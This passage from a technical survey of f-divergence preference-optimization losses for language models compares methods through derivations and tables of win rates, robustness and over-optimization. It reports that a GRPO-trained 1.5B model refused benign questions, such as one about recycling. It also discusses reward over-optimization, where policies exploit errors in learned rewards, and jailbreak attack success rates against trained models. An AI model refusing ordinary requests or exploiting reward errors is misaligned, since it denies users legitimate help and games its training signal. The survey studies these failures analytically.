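| KL(chosen ‖ rejected), conjugate form | 4.3 | 53.7 | 59.1 | 47.3 | 49.1 |

GRPO had an average math rank of 4.9. Individual f-GRPO variants ranked better than GRPO in 30 of 36 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in five. The best variant, Jensen–Shannon, had small but fairly steady gains. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, it beat GRPO in all six settings, by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. Some of the other differences in rank depend on very few answers. In one setting, the Pearson variant scored 10.4 percent on the 2024 AIME contest and GRPO scored 8.5 percent, a difference of nine correct answers out of 480 samples from 30 problems. The results have no error bars, so the order of the six divergences is uncertain.

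The differences in safety are much larger. On the 7B model, DPO's robustness score was 37.5, compared with 80.6 for the preference loss based on KL(rejected ‖ chosen). Average scores on three benchmarks of general ability stayed between 47 and 49 for every method trained on preferences alone, so the 7B models gained robustness without losing much ability. However, a quarter of the robustness score measures separation, which these losses directly encourage. Attack success rates do not include separation, and they also differed widely. Attacks from the SALAD set succeeded 78.9 percent of the time against the DPO model and 8.8 percent against the model trained with the KL(rejected ‖ chosen) loss.

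The same experiment casts doubt on how much the choice of divergence explains robustness. KTO and the total variation loss are supposed to estimate the same divergence, yet KTO's robustness was 46.3 on the 7B model and 37.3 on the smaller one, compared with 69.3 and 57.4 for total variation. BCO and the Jensen–Shannon loss were closer, at 59.0 and 57.8 on the 7B model. Details such as the baseline and the scale of the loss can evidently matter as much as a change of divergence.

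With robustness and ability weighted equally, the hybrid performed better than the preference loss alone for four of six divergences on the 7B model, but for only two on the 1.5B model. Reinforcement learning alone did much worse. It relied on a learned reward model, since no program can check whether an answer is safe. Haldar, Mei and colleagues report that the 1.5B model trained with GRPO refused even a question about how recycling reduces a carbon footprint, and they call this behavior blanket refusal. But attacks from AdvBench succeeded against the model 98 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with that description. The scoring may not have recognized its unusual refusals, such as "I am not providing any content", as refusals.

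### Extension to ranked lists

Haldar, Xing and Song extend the method to annotations that rank several responses. Their loss, f-RPO (ranked f-divergence preference optimization), keeps the terms for chosen and rejected responses, but a response in the middle of a list counts as chosen relative to those below it and as rejected relative to those above. The loss gives more weight to high-ranked responses in the chosen role and to comparisons between distant ranks. With two responses, f-RPO is the same as the preference loss in the previous experiments.

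The theory assumes that a fixed quality score determines every ranking, without the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, so $R$ depends only on a response's percentile. For pairs, a response better than 90 percent of the others has $R=0.9/0.1=9$, no matter how much better it is. For lists of five with the paper's weights, the same response has $R\approx19$. Under the density-ratio formula, lengthening the list at a fixed $\beta$ therefore also strengthens the tilt, which makes it harder to interpret Haldar, Xing and Song's finding that performance improves with longer lists.

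The implicit rewards at the optimum provably follow the true ranking, provided a policy can realize the best test function. The policy's own probabilities follow this ranking only if $\beta$ is small enough for the reward differences to outweigh any opposing differences in the reference model's log-probabilities.

The experiments used five responses to each prompt, written by instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and ranked by a reward model. Keeping only prompts whose neighboring responses in the ranking differed by at least 0.5 in reward left 1,675 for training and 369 for testing. Before this filtering, the smallest model wrote the lowest-ranked response in 80 percent of cases. A policy could therefore do fairly well by recognizing that model's style, without judging quality in a way that would apply to other responses.

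They compared all six divergences on Qwen2.5-0.5B by Spearman correlation. This is 1 when the policy ranks the five test responses exactly as the reward model does, and it averages zero for a random order. Each figure is an average over five runs, with standard errors of at most 0.004.

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| f-RPO, KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | 0.165 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 |
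| Ranked version of DPO | 0.113 |
| f-RPO, Pearson | 0.105 |
| f-RPO, Jensen–Shannon | 0.104 |
| Ordinary DPO on pairs | 0.100 |
| f-RPO, squared Hellinger | 0.094 |
| f-RPO, KL(chosen ‖ rejected), conjugate form | 0.093 |
| Base model | 0.031 |

Two of the six divergences beat the ranked version of DPO and the other four did worse, so the advantage depends on the particular loss, not just on estimating a divergence from ranked data. The correlations are low in absolute terms. On Qwen2.5-7B they were much higher but closer together, at 0.486 for total variation, 0.453 for ranked DPO and 0.439 for the untrained model. This test checks the theory only indirectly, because it orders responses by average log-probability per token, while the theorem's main guarantee concerns the implicit reward.

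The two best variants also improved the models' generated text. GPT-4.1 mini compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with the corresponding base model's answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 55.3 | 65.8 | 94.8 |
| f-RPO, KL(rejected ‖ chosen) | 70.1 | 51.2 | 69.1 | 88.3 |
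| Mallows-RCPO | 58.8 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 |
| Ranked version of DPO | 56.5 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |

Mallows-RCPO is another method for ranked lists, based on a different statistical model of how people rank. Base models often fail to answer an instruction at all, so a trained model can achieve a high win rate against them by learning to respond in the right format. All methods used the same learning rate and the same value of $\beta$, and tuning these for each method might change the gaps between methods.

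KL(rejected ‖ chosen) did well in all three kinds of experiment, while the conjugate form of KL(chosen ‖ rejected) came last or close to last. The density-ratio formula does not explain this difference, because it gives both losses the same optimum. Their gradients, however, differ from the first step, when all implicit rewards are zero. The KL(rejected ‖ chosen) loss then weights chosen and rejected responses equally, while the conjugate form gives a rejected response only 0.37 times the weight of a chosen one, and this weight shrinks further as the response becomes less probable. The conjugate form may therefore suppress bad responses too weakly. KLDO starts with equal weights, which could explain why a KL loss came first in the 2025 experiments and did poorly in the 2026 ones, though the two studies also used different attacks and scoring.

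## Changing the penalty instead of the matching divergence

EXO, f-PO and Bregman preference optimization take their target from the RLHF objective, which penalizes KL divergence from the reference model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replaced this penalty with other f-divergences because they suspected that it made models' outputs less diverse. Their method, f-DPO, has a different target for each divergence. Later work changed the penalty to protect the policy from errors in the reward.

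### From a penalty to a loss on pairs

f-DPO starts from the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(v),\qquad v=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective. If every response has positive probability, $r-\beta f'(v)$ must therefore be the same for all responses to a prompt:

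$$r(x,y)=\beta f'(v)+\lambda(x).$$

The term $\lambda(x)$ cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does in DPO. Putting the trainable policy in place of the optimum gives the f-DPO loss for one pair,

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(v_w)-\beta f'(v_l)\big).$$

For the usual KL penalty $f'(v)=\log v+1$, and this is DPO.

The derivation fails if the best policy gives some response a probability of zero. That probability can't fall any further, so the response's reward may be lower than the formula implies. The chi-squared penalty, $f(v)=\tfrac12(v-1)^2$, has this problem. In the example with responses A, B and C at $\beta=0.5$, the best policy under this penalty gives them probabilities of 0, 0.36 and 0.64. The formula puts B's reward 0.6 above A's, although the true difference is 1.

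Wang and colleagues prove that f-DPO is valid if $f'$ is invertible and undefined at zero. Both KL divergences, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha family for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 meet this condition, while chi-squared and total variation do not. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any smooth $f$, convex or not, whose slope has a limit at zero, f-DPO is valid if and only if $f'(v)$ goes to $-\infty$ as $v$ goes to 0.

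### How the target moves

The next table gives the optimal policies for the example at $\beta=1$, derived from the definitions. It omits constants from $f'$, since they cancel.

| Penalty | $f'(v)$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(policy ‖ reference), as in DPO | $\log v$ | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.5$ | $-2/\sqrt{v}$ | 0.195 | 0.248 | 0.556 |
| KL(reference ‖ policy) | $-1/v$ | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 |
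| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2v}{1+v}$ | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.813 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | $v+\log v$ | 0.326 | 0.335 | 0.339 |

Part of the change in the target comes only from the penalty's scale. Near the reference model, the combined chi-squared and KL penalty has twice the curvature of KL alone, so it acts much like DPO with $\beta$ doubled. DPO's target at $\beta=2$ is 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353. The Jensen–Shannon generator has half the curvature of KL, and its target is fairly close to DPO's at $\beta=0.5$. Comparing penalties at a single $\beta$ therefore mixes the effect of a penalty's shape with the effect of its strength.

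The same divergence name can have opposite meanings in f-DPO (Wang et al.) and f-PO (Han et al.). DPO is the reverse-KL member of f-DPO, because its penalty is KL(policy ‖ reference), but it is the forward-KL member of f-PO. Both methods use the same alpha generator, so raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moves f-DPO away from DPO and f-PO toward it. Results on "Jensen–Shannon" or "$\alpha=0.5$" from one method are therefore not direct evidence about the other.

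Wang and colleagues also relate the penalty to expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They prove that the difference in this error between two models is at most the average of $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over prompts. Since the error cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches an eighth of a nat on every prompt. In their experiments, calibration error grew during training, and a larger $\beta$ limited the growth.

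### Errors in the reward

Errors in a learned reward carry over to the target, so a policy that matches the target more closely also reproduces those errors more closely. If training reaches the target, changing only the matching divergence does not help, but changing the penalty can, because the penalty determines how much probability the target gives to a response that the reward model overrates.

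Suppose the reference model produces a useless response D once in a million samples, and the reward model scores it 10 points above every other response. The table gives D's probability under the target for each penalty, again derived from the definitions.

| Penalty | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL(policy ‖ reference) | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.5$ | 96% | 99% |
| KL(reference ‖ policy) | 90% | 95% |
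| Jensen–Shannon | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.0009% | 0.0018% |

At $\beta=1$, three of the alternatives give D far more probability than the standard KL penalty does. At $\beta=0.5$, only the combined chi-squared and KL penalty keeps D rare. The marginal penalty for making a response more probable is $\beta f'(v)$. As $v$ increases from 1, it rises by at most $0.69\beta$ under Jensen–Shannon, $\beta$ under KL(reference ‖ policy) and $2\beta$ under the alpha penalty at 0.5. A response whose reward advantage exceeds that limit receives a large share of the probability, however rare it was under the reference policy. The marginal penalty rises without limit under both standard KL and chi-squared, but only logarithmically under KL.

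These properties hold at the optimum, which training on a fixed dataset may never reach. The dataset probably has no pair containing D, so f-DPO would raise D's probability only if the network generalized incorrectly from other pairs.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than exponentially. Such policies may be no more useful than the reference model. If the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is light-tailed but has no upper limit, the standard KL penalty is enough. The optimal policy's true value then grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to 0.

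Kwa and colleagues' measurements are mildly reassuring. They scored random token sequences with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They also scored ordinary Llama output with Starling. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. But their positive result requires errors to be independent of true value, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

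A chi-squared penalty would rule out the heavy-tailed failure whenever the reward has finite variance under the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's expected reward can then exceed the reference model's by at most the reward's standard deviation times $\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}$, where $D_{\chi^2}$ is the penalty above. A policy with a tiny chi-squared divergence therefore cannot gain a huge amount of reward.

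### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong measure of how far a policy can move before its reward estimates become unreliable. A reward model trained on the reference model's responses is accurate for typical responses of that kind. Let $\epsilon^2$ be its mean squared error there. Its average absolute error on another policy's responses is then

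$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[v\,|\text{error}|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}}\;\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v]=1+2D_{\chi^2}.$$

The coverage coefficient $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ is 1 for the reference model and grows when the policy favors responses that the reference model rarely gives. It can be large even when the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is small. For example, the KL-penalized policy that answers D 2.2 percent of the time is only 0.19 nats from the reference model, but its coverage coefficient is about 465, so the bound on its reward error is more than 20 times the reference model's.

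Coverage coefficients also describe how much data an algorithm needs. If an algorithm's guarantee relies on single-policy concentrability, the data it needs to compete with a given policy depends only on how well that policy is covered. The algorithm can always compete with the reference model, whose coefficient is 1, even if the data cover other policies badly. Under all-policy concentrability, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent. Huang and colleagues place DPO in this second category, which has the weaker guarantee.

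Their method, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), replaces the logarithm in DPO's margin:

$$m_\chi=\beta\,(v_w+\log v_w)-\beta\,(v_l+\log v_l).$$

It also clips this margin to the range from $-2R_{\max}$ to $2R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The $v$ term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from an added KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero, as the derivation requires. Any positive weight up to 1 on the KL penalty gives the same guarantee.

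The new margin greatly limits how much the target can raise a response's probability above its reference probability. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the maximum increase is a factor of roughly $1+R_{\max}/\beta$, compared with $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ under KL. For $R_{\max}=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, these factors are 21 and 485 million.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy, without any penalty, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that $\chi$PO learns from $n$ pairs. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to a constant factor, every comparison policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies

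$$J(\bar\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim a\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\bar\pi}}{n}}+\beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\bar\pi}+\frac{a^2}{\beta n}.$$

The number $a$ depends on the range of the rewards and the size of the policy class, but not on coverage. The first term comes from limited data, the second from the penalty holding the policy back, and the third from over-optimization. The third term grows as $\beta$ shrinks. With $\beta$ proportional to $a/\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\bar\pi}n}$, all three terms are of the same order, but this choice requires the coverage coefficient, which a developer rarely knows. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $a/\sqrt{n}$ avoids this requirement, but the bound then grows with $\mathcal{C}^{\bar\pi}$ instead of its square root.

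The proof relies on several assumptions:

- the reference model wrote both responses in each pair;
- preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with a bounded reward;
- the network can represent the optimum of the penalized objective;
- its implicit rewards stay within a known range.

Huang and colleagues show that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be circular. The guarantee is also loose in absolute terms, because $a$ contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$. With $R_{\max}=2$, that factor alone multiplies the data needed for a given accuracy by about 3,000. The theorem is more useful for understanding how coverage matters than for deciding how many pairs to collect.

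A constructed example illustrates $\chi$PO's advantage over DPO. The reference model gives a decent response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two other responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$. All remaining responses have a reward of 0. A dataset of $n$ pairs may well contain neither of the two rare responses, so the fitted reward can swap their values. If this happens with $n=100$ and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's target gives the rare response with a true reward of 0 60 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for $\chi$PO's target. Tuning $\beta$ helps both methods, but even at the best value for each, the average reward is lower than from always giving the decent response, by 0.08 for DPO and 0.02 for $\chi$PO. Huang and colleagues extend the construction to show that DPO has no good value of $\beta$ in general, and that adding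 a supervised fine-tuning loss does not fix this.

Some algorithms can avoid the weakness of KL. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that a KL-penalized method needs only single-policy concentrability if it first subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward. They also prove that the amount of data needed under KL must grow with the coverage coefficient. When $f$ is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number, their method needs neither the allowance nor a coverage condition. Chi-squared qualifies because its curvature is constant, but the curvature of KL is $1/v$, which approaches zero for responses that the policy strongly favors.

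Zhao and colleagues measure performance on the penalized objective rather than the true reward, which Huang and colleagues measure, so this result does not mean that a chi-squared penalty makes up for missing data. The penalized optimum barely uses responses that the data cover poorly, so errors on those responses have little effect on the penalized objective. For language models, $\chi$PO is attractive in practice because it needs no separate estimate of uncertainty, which is hard to compute for a large network.

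### Sharper policies and capped margins

The choice of matching divergence can still affect over-optimization, because hard labels move the optimum. With many labels per pair and little smoothing, the alpha loss leads to the KL-penalized target with coefficient $\alpha\beta$ instead of $\beta$. Suppose responses are numbers, the reference model draws them from a standard normal distribution, and the reward is the number itself. The reward-tilted target is then a normal distribution with mean $1/\beta$ and variance 1, at a KL divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$ from the reference model. The alpha loss multiplies this divergence by $1/\alpha^2$.

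Now suppose the labels follow the reward $y$, but people actually value a response at $y-y^2/8$. The table gives the outcome at $\beta=0.5$.

| Loss | Mean of the policy | KL from the reference model | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.5$ | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.25$ | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.1$ | 20 | 200 | −30 |

Moderate sharpening helps here because $\beta=0.5$ was too cautious, but stronger sharpening is very harmful. With the usual smoothing of $\varepsilon=0.001$, the effect at $\alpha=0.1$ is much weaker than in the table but does not disappear.

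The low weight that EXO and the alpha loss at small $\alpha$ put on badly misordered pairs could also limit the damage, as could their finite best margin. The low weight reduces the influence of random labeling mistakes but not of a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, because most pairs are then consistent with that bias.

How much a margin cap helps depends on the formula for the margin. Under DPO's log-ratio margin, the policy can move very far before it reaches the cap, so the cap barely limits how much the chosen response's probability can rise. The same is true for EXO. With the $\chi$PO margin at $\beta=0.05$, a cap of 6.9 prevents the chosen response from becoming more than about 134 times as probable as under the reference model, unless the rejected response also becomes more probable.

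### Tests of over-optimization

Ji and colleagues report reward over-optimization in their experiments despite the KL penalty. They suggest that an accurate reward model matters more for EXO and reinforcement learning than for DPO, because mode-seeking methods concentrate on the responses with the highest predicted reward. They recommend updating the reward model as the policy changes and accounting for its uncertainty.

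Their clearest example is best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates 128 responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. In dialogue, the reward model preferred these responses to the dataset's chosen ones 98.2 percent of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 63.0 percent of the time. For EXO trained with the reward model, the rates were 87.2 and 60.0 percent. The two judges may differ in strictness, so over-optimization may not explain the whole gap. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop for best-of-$N$ to its disregard for distance from the starting model. However, choosing the best of 128 can move the policy by a KL divergence of at most 3.9 nats. The coverage coefficient, which can reach 64, shows the possible error more clearly.

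Huang and colleagues tested $\chi$PO against DPO by training Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with those of a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
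| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the experiment, $\chi$PO's performance degrades far less than DPO's with a small $\beta$ and long training. At the same $\beta$, $\chi$PO also stays much closer to the reference model, as its stronger penalty would suggest. But the best results of the two methods differ by only 0.7 points, well within the error, so it remains unclear whether $\chi$PO beats a DPO run with a well-chosen $\beta$ and early stopping.

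Pipano and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and $\beta=0.01$. Their method, SquaredPO, is f-DPO with the nonconvex function $f(v)=\tfrac12(\log v)^2$, so $f'(v)=(\log v)/v$. GPT-4 compared 512 summaries from each trained model with those of the model before training.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
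| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

DPO again gets worse with longer training, while SquaredPO does not. But SquaredPO never wins more than 51 percent of comparisons, so it does not clearly improve on the starting model either. The likely reason is its margin formula. At $\beta=0.01$, reaching a margin of 5 by lowering only the rejected response's log-probability takes a reduction of 500 nats in DPO but only 4.7 in SquaredPO. SquaredPO's loss therefore becomes small, and training slows down, while the policy is still close to the reference model. Pipano and colleagues did not tune $\beta$ for SquaredPO, and a smaller value might allow more improvement as well as more damage.

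SquaredPO is designed to prevent likelihood displacement, in which training makes even the chosen responses less probable. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6 percent kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2 percent under SquaredPO. The proposed explanation is that the f-DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes changes only to responses in the dataset. If $f$ has its minimum below $v=1$, the optimum of that objective can make all of those responses less probable. DPO's generator, $v\log v$, has its minimum at 0.37, while SquaredPO's has its minimum at 1.

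The position of the minimum cannot fully explain the improvement. Adding a multiple of $v-1$ to $f$ moves the minimum but changes neither the divergence over all responses nor the f-DPO loss. For example, the generator $v\log v-(v-1)$ has its minimum at exactly 1 and still gives the DPO loss. A more plausible cause is that SquaredPO's $f'$ is steep at small $v$, so making any response much less probable incurs a large penalty. $\chi$PO lacks this protection. When $v$ is small, $v+\log v$ is almost the same as $\log v$, so the chi-squared term restrains the policy from making responses more probable but does little to stop it from making them less probable.

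## Measured win rates, diversity and distance from the reference model

Three papers contain most of the evidence on how these losses perform in training. Ji and colleagues compared EXO with DPO in 2024. Han and colleagues tested f-PO and compared it with EXO's published results. Kim and colleagues then ran f-DPO, f-PO and their own Bregman losses in the same setup. The models are now old and small. GPT-2 large dates from 2019, most of the other results come from Pythia-2.8B, and the largest models have 8 billion parameters.

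Most of the results are win rates. A judge, nearly always GPT-4, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The trained model's response is compared with either a response from the supervised fine-tuned model it started from or the chosen response in the dataset. For the small models, each paper used 100 prompts and showed GPT-4 every pair in both orders. A win rate near 50 percent then has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the difference between two methods has a standard error of up to about 7 points, which is larger than many of the published differences.

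### Reward at a given distance

In the most controlled experiment, Ji and colleagues gave GPT-2 large the opening of a movie review and trained it to complete the review in a positive tone. The reward was the log-odds that a sentiment classifier assigned to "positive", so they knew the true reward, which is unknown for human preferences. They trained with EXO and DPO on pairs labeled by this classifier. In a separate comparison, they used a reward model fitted to the preference data to train with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and with versions of EXO and DPO that use $K$ responses per prompt.

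The EXO paper plots average reward against KL divergence from the reference model for many checkpoints, using four completions to each of 512 openings. At equal KL, EXO had a higher average reward than the other methods in both comparisons. With training on preference pairs, it led DPO by a wide margin. It also reached a high reward in fewer training steps than DPO or PPO.

This is the best evidence for EXO, because a method cannot look good on such a plot just by moving farther from the reference model. However, the plot ranks methods by reverse KL to the target, which EXO is designed to reduce. If two policies have the same KL from the reference model, the one with more reward has the higher regularized reward at every $\beta$, and so the lower reverse KL to the target. Reverse KL is the right criterion for a developer who wants to maximize the RLHF objective, but it does not measure any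 other advantage DPO may have, such as variety.

EXO's results had nearly converged by $K=8$ responses per prompt. DPO did better with four responses than with pairs, but worse with eight than with four. Ji and colleagues see this as confirmation that the forward KL spreads probability too widely, since a larger $K$ brings the loss closer to the true forward KL. Their explanation is plausible, because extra samples should otherwise help.

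The scale of the rewards may also have affected the results. The rewards were divided by 0.1 before the weights were computed, so a response whose reward is 0.5 higher than another's gets 148 times the weight. The forward-KL loss then mostly raises the probability of the best response in the group and makes little use of the reward differences among the others. The reverse-KL loss contains the logarithms of the weights, so it uses every reward. This could explain why EXO learned more from the same samples, but not why DPO got worse with more of them. A comparison of two values of $K$ on one task is also weak evidence for a trend.

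### EXO's win rates

Ji and colleagues next trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, a public dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic HH, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. The table gives win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4. "Best of 128" is best-of-$N$ sampling from the starting model with $N = 128$.

| Method | TL;DR, against starting model | TL;DR, against chosen | HH, against chosen |
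|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 | 37.0 |
| EXO on pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| DPO with reward model | 70.0 | 41.0 | 49.0 |
| PPO | 77.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| EXO with reward model | 88.5 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| Best of 128 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 63.0 |

When trained on preference pairs, EXO has a higher win rate against the chosen responses than DPO, by 24.5 points on TL;DR and 14 on HH. The TL;DR gap is far too large to be due to chance in which prompts were sampled, and the HH gap is about two standard errors.

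EXO with a reward model also beats PPO. Both methods reduce the reverse KL to a reward-tilted target, but PPO used its default $\beta$ of 0.1, while EXO's settings amount to 0.05. The researchers tried ten PPO configurations on the human-preference datasets, varying the learning rates, batch size and number of steps, but they do not list $\beta$ among the settings they tuned. Some of EXO's lead may therefore come from its target's stronger tilt toward reward.

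The same paper is the only one of the three with a human evaluation. The researchers trained ChatGLM2-6B on 83,000 human preferences about answers to instructions, then compared its answers on 100 test instructions, with three annotators for each comparison. EXO led DPO by 10 points according to GPT-4 and by 7 according to the annotators. It is reassuring that EXO led in both evaluations, although a 7-point lead on 100 instructions could be chance.

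### The alpha sweep and six divergences

Han and colleagues reused this setup for f-PO, with the same Pythia model, datasets and judge. As they varied $\alpha$ on HH pairs, the win rate changed smoothly, with results like EXO's near $\alpha=0$ and like DPO's near $\alpha=1$. The best $\alpha$ was 0.1. They then compared six divergences. The alpha divergence, with $\alpha=0.1$, generally performed best, beating DPO by more than 20 points in the best case. Jeffreys was also competitive.

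The comparison gave the alpha divergence an advantage because it was the only one of the six with a tunable parameter, which the researchers had tuned on the same task. The table compares their best version with EXO, whose figures they copied from the earlier paper.

| Training | Method | TL;DR, against starting model | TL;DR, against chosen | HH, against starting model | HH, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
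| On pairs | EXO | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| On pairs | f-PO | 84.0 | 61.5 | 80.5 | 56.0 |
| With reward model | EXO | 84.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| With reward model | f-PO | 87.5 | 60.0 | 85.0 | 63.5 |

Han and colleagues conclude that f-PO outperforms EXO by a significant margin in both kinds of training. But in their table, EXO does better on summaries from reward-model training, winning 64.0 percent of comparisons with the chosen responses to f-PO's 60.0 percent. The other gaps range from 1 to 7.5 points, so most are within one standard error.

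Some of the scores that Han and colleagues copied from the EXO paper also differ from those in its conference version. They list EXO at 84.5 against the starting model on TL;DR, but the conference version gives 88.5, which would put EXO ahead of f-PO there too. They list PPO's scores on HH as 66.5 and 52.0, compared with 64.5 and 49.0 in the conference version. They cite a preprint with a slightly different title, *Towards efficient and exact optimization of language model alignment*, so they probably took the numbers from an earlier version.

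A large gap on pairs is also doubtful in theory, because the alpha loss at 0.1 is nearly a scaled copy of the EXO loss. Both groups used Adam, so the two losses should produce similar models. The gap of 5 to 7.5 points on HH more likely comes from the selection of $\alpha$, chance, or differences between the two groups' training runs. With a reward model, f-PO also had a different target, since its settings amount to a $\beta$ of 0.035, compared with EXO's 0.05.

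### Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters

For larger models, Han and colleagues used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, training two versions of each. The "Base" versions had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on a public dataset, and the "Instruct" versions were the developers' own chat models. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge, and corrects the win rate for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult queries and compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4.

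| Model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | f-PO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | f-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 23.7 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 28.2 |
| Llama Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 45.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 33.5 |

All the f-PO models used SimPO's margin, which has no reference model, so the relevant comparison is with SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, f-PO gains an average of 1.3 points over SimPO. The large gains over DPO therefore come mostly from the margin, and none of these results tests matching to the reward-tilted target.

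The 4.8-point gain of Llama Base on Arena-Hard is unlikely to come from noise in the judging, because the 95 percent interval for one score on this benchmark is typically about two points either way. But the loss is almost the same as SimPO's at this model's $\alpha$ of 0.99, and Han and colleagues took SimPO's scores from its original paper instead of training it again. Differences in tuning or between training runs are therefore more plausible causes than the difference in loss. The same caution applies to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of general ability, where f-PO raised the average from 22.7 to 24.0 for Llama Instruct and from 16.9 to 18.9 for Mistral Base.

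A further problem with the Llama Instruct comparison is that sources disagree about which preference dataset f-PO used. The SimPO team released two for this model, and the choice between them affects scores more than the choice of loss does. According to Kim and colleagues, SimPO scored 44.7 on AlpacaEval 2 with the older dataset and 53.7 with the newer one. DPO scored 40.3 in the table above and 48.2 with the newer data. Kim and colleagues say that f-PO used the older dataset, which would put it 0.6 points ahead of SimPO. But Han and colleagues name the newer one in their appendix, which would put f-PO 8.4 points behind SimPO and 2.9 behind DPO. f-PO's score fits the older data better, but only the training records could confirm which dataset it used.

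### One setup for three families

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues ran the baselines themselves instead of copying their results. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses in HH, then trained every method from that model with the same data, batch size, learning rate and $\beta$ of 0.1. Besides win rates, they measured entropy, which is higher when output is more varied. They calculated it from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its own responses.

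| Family | Loss | Win rate against chosen | Win rate against starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 33.5 | – | 3.51 |
| All three | DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 |
| f-DPO | KL(reference ‖ policy) penalty | 34.5 | 55.5 | 3.35 |
| f-DPO | Alpha penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 47.5 | 64.0 | 3.13 |
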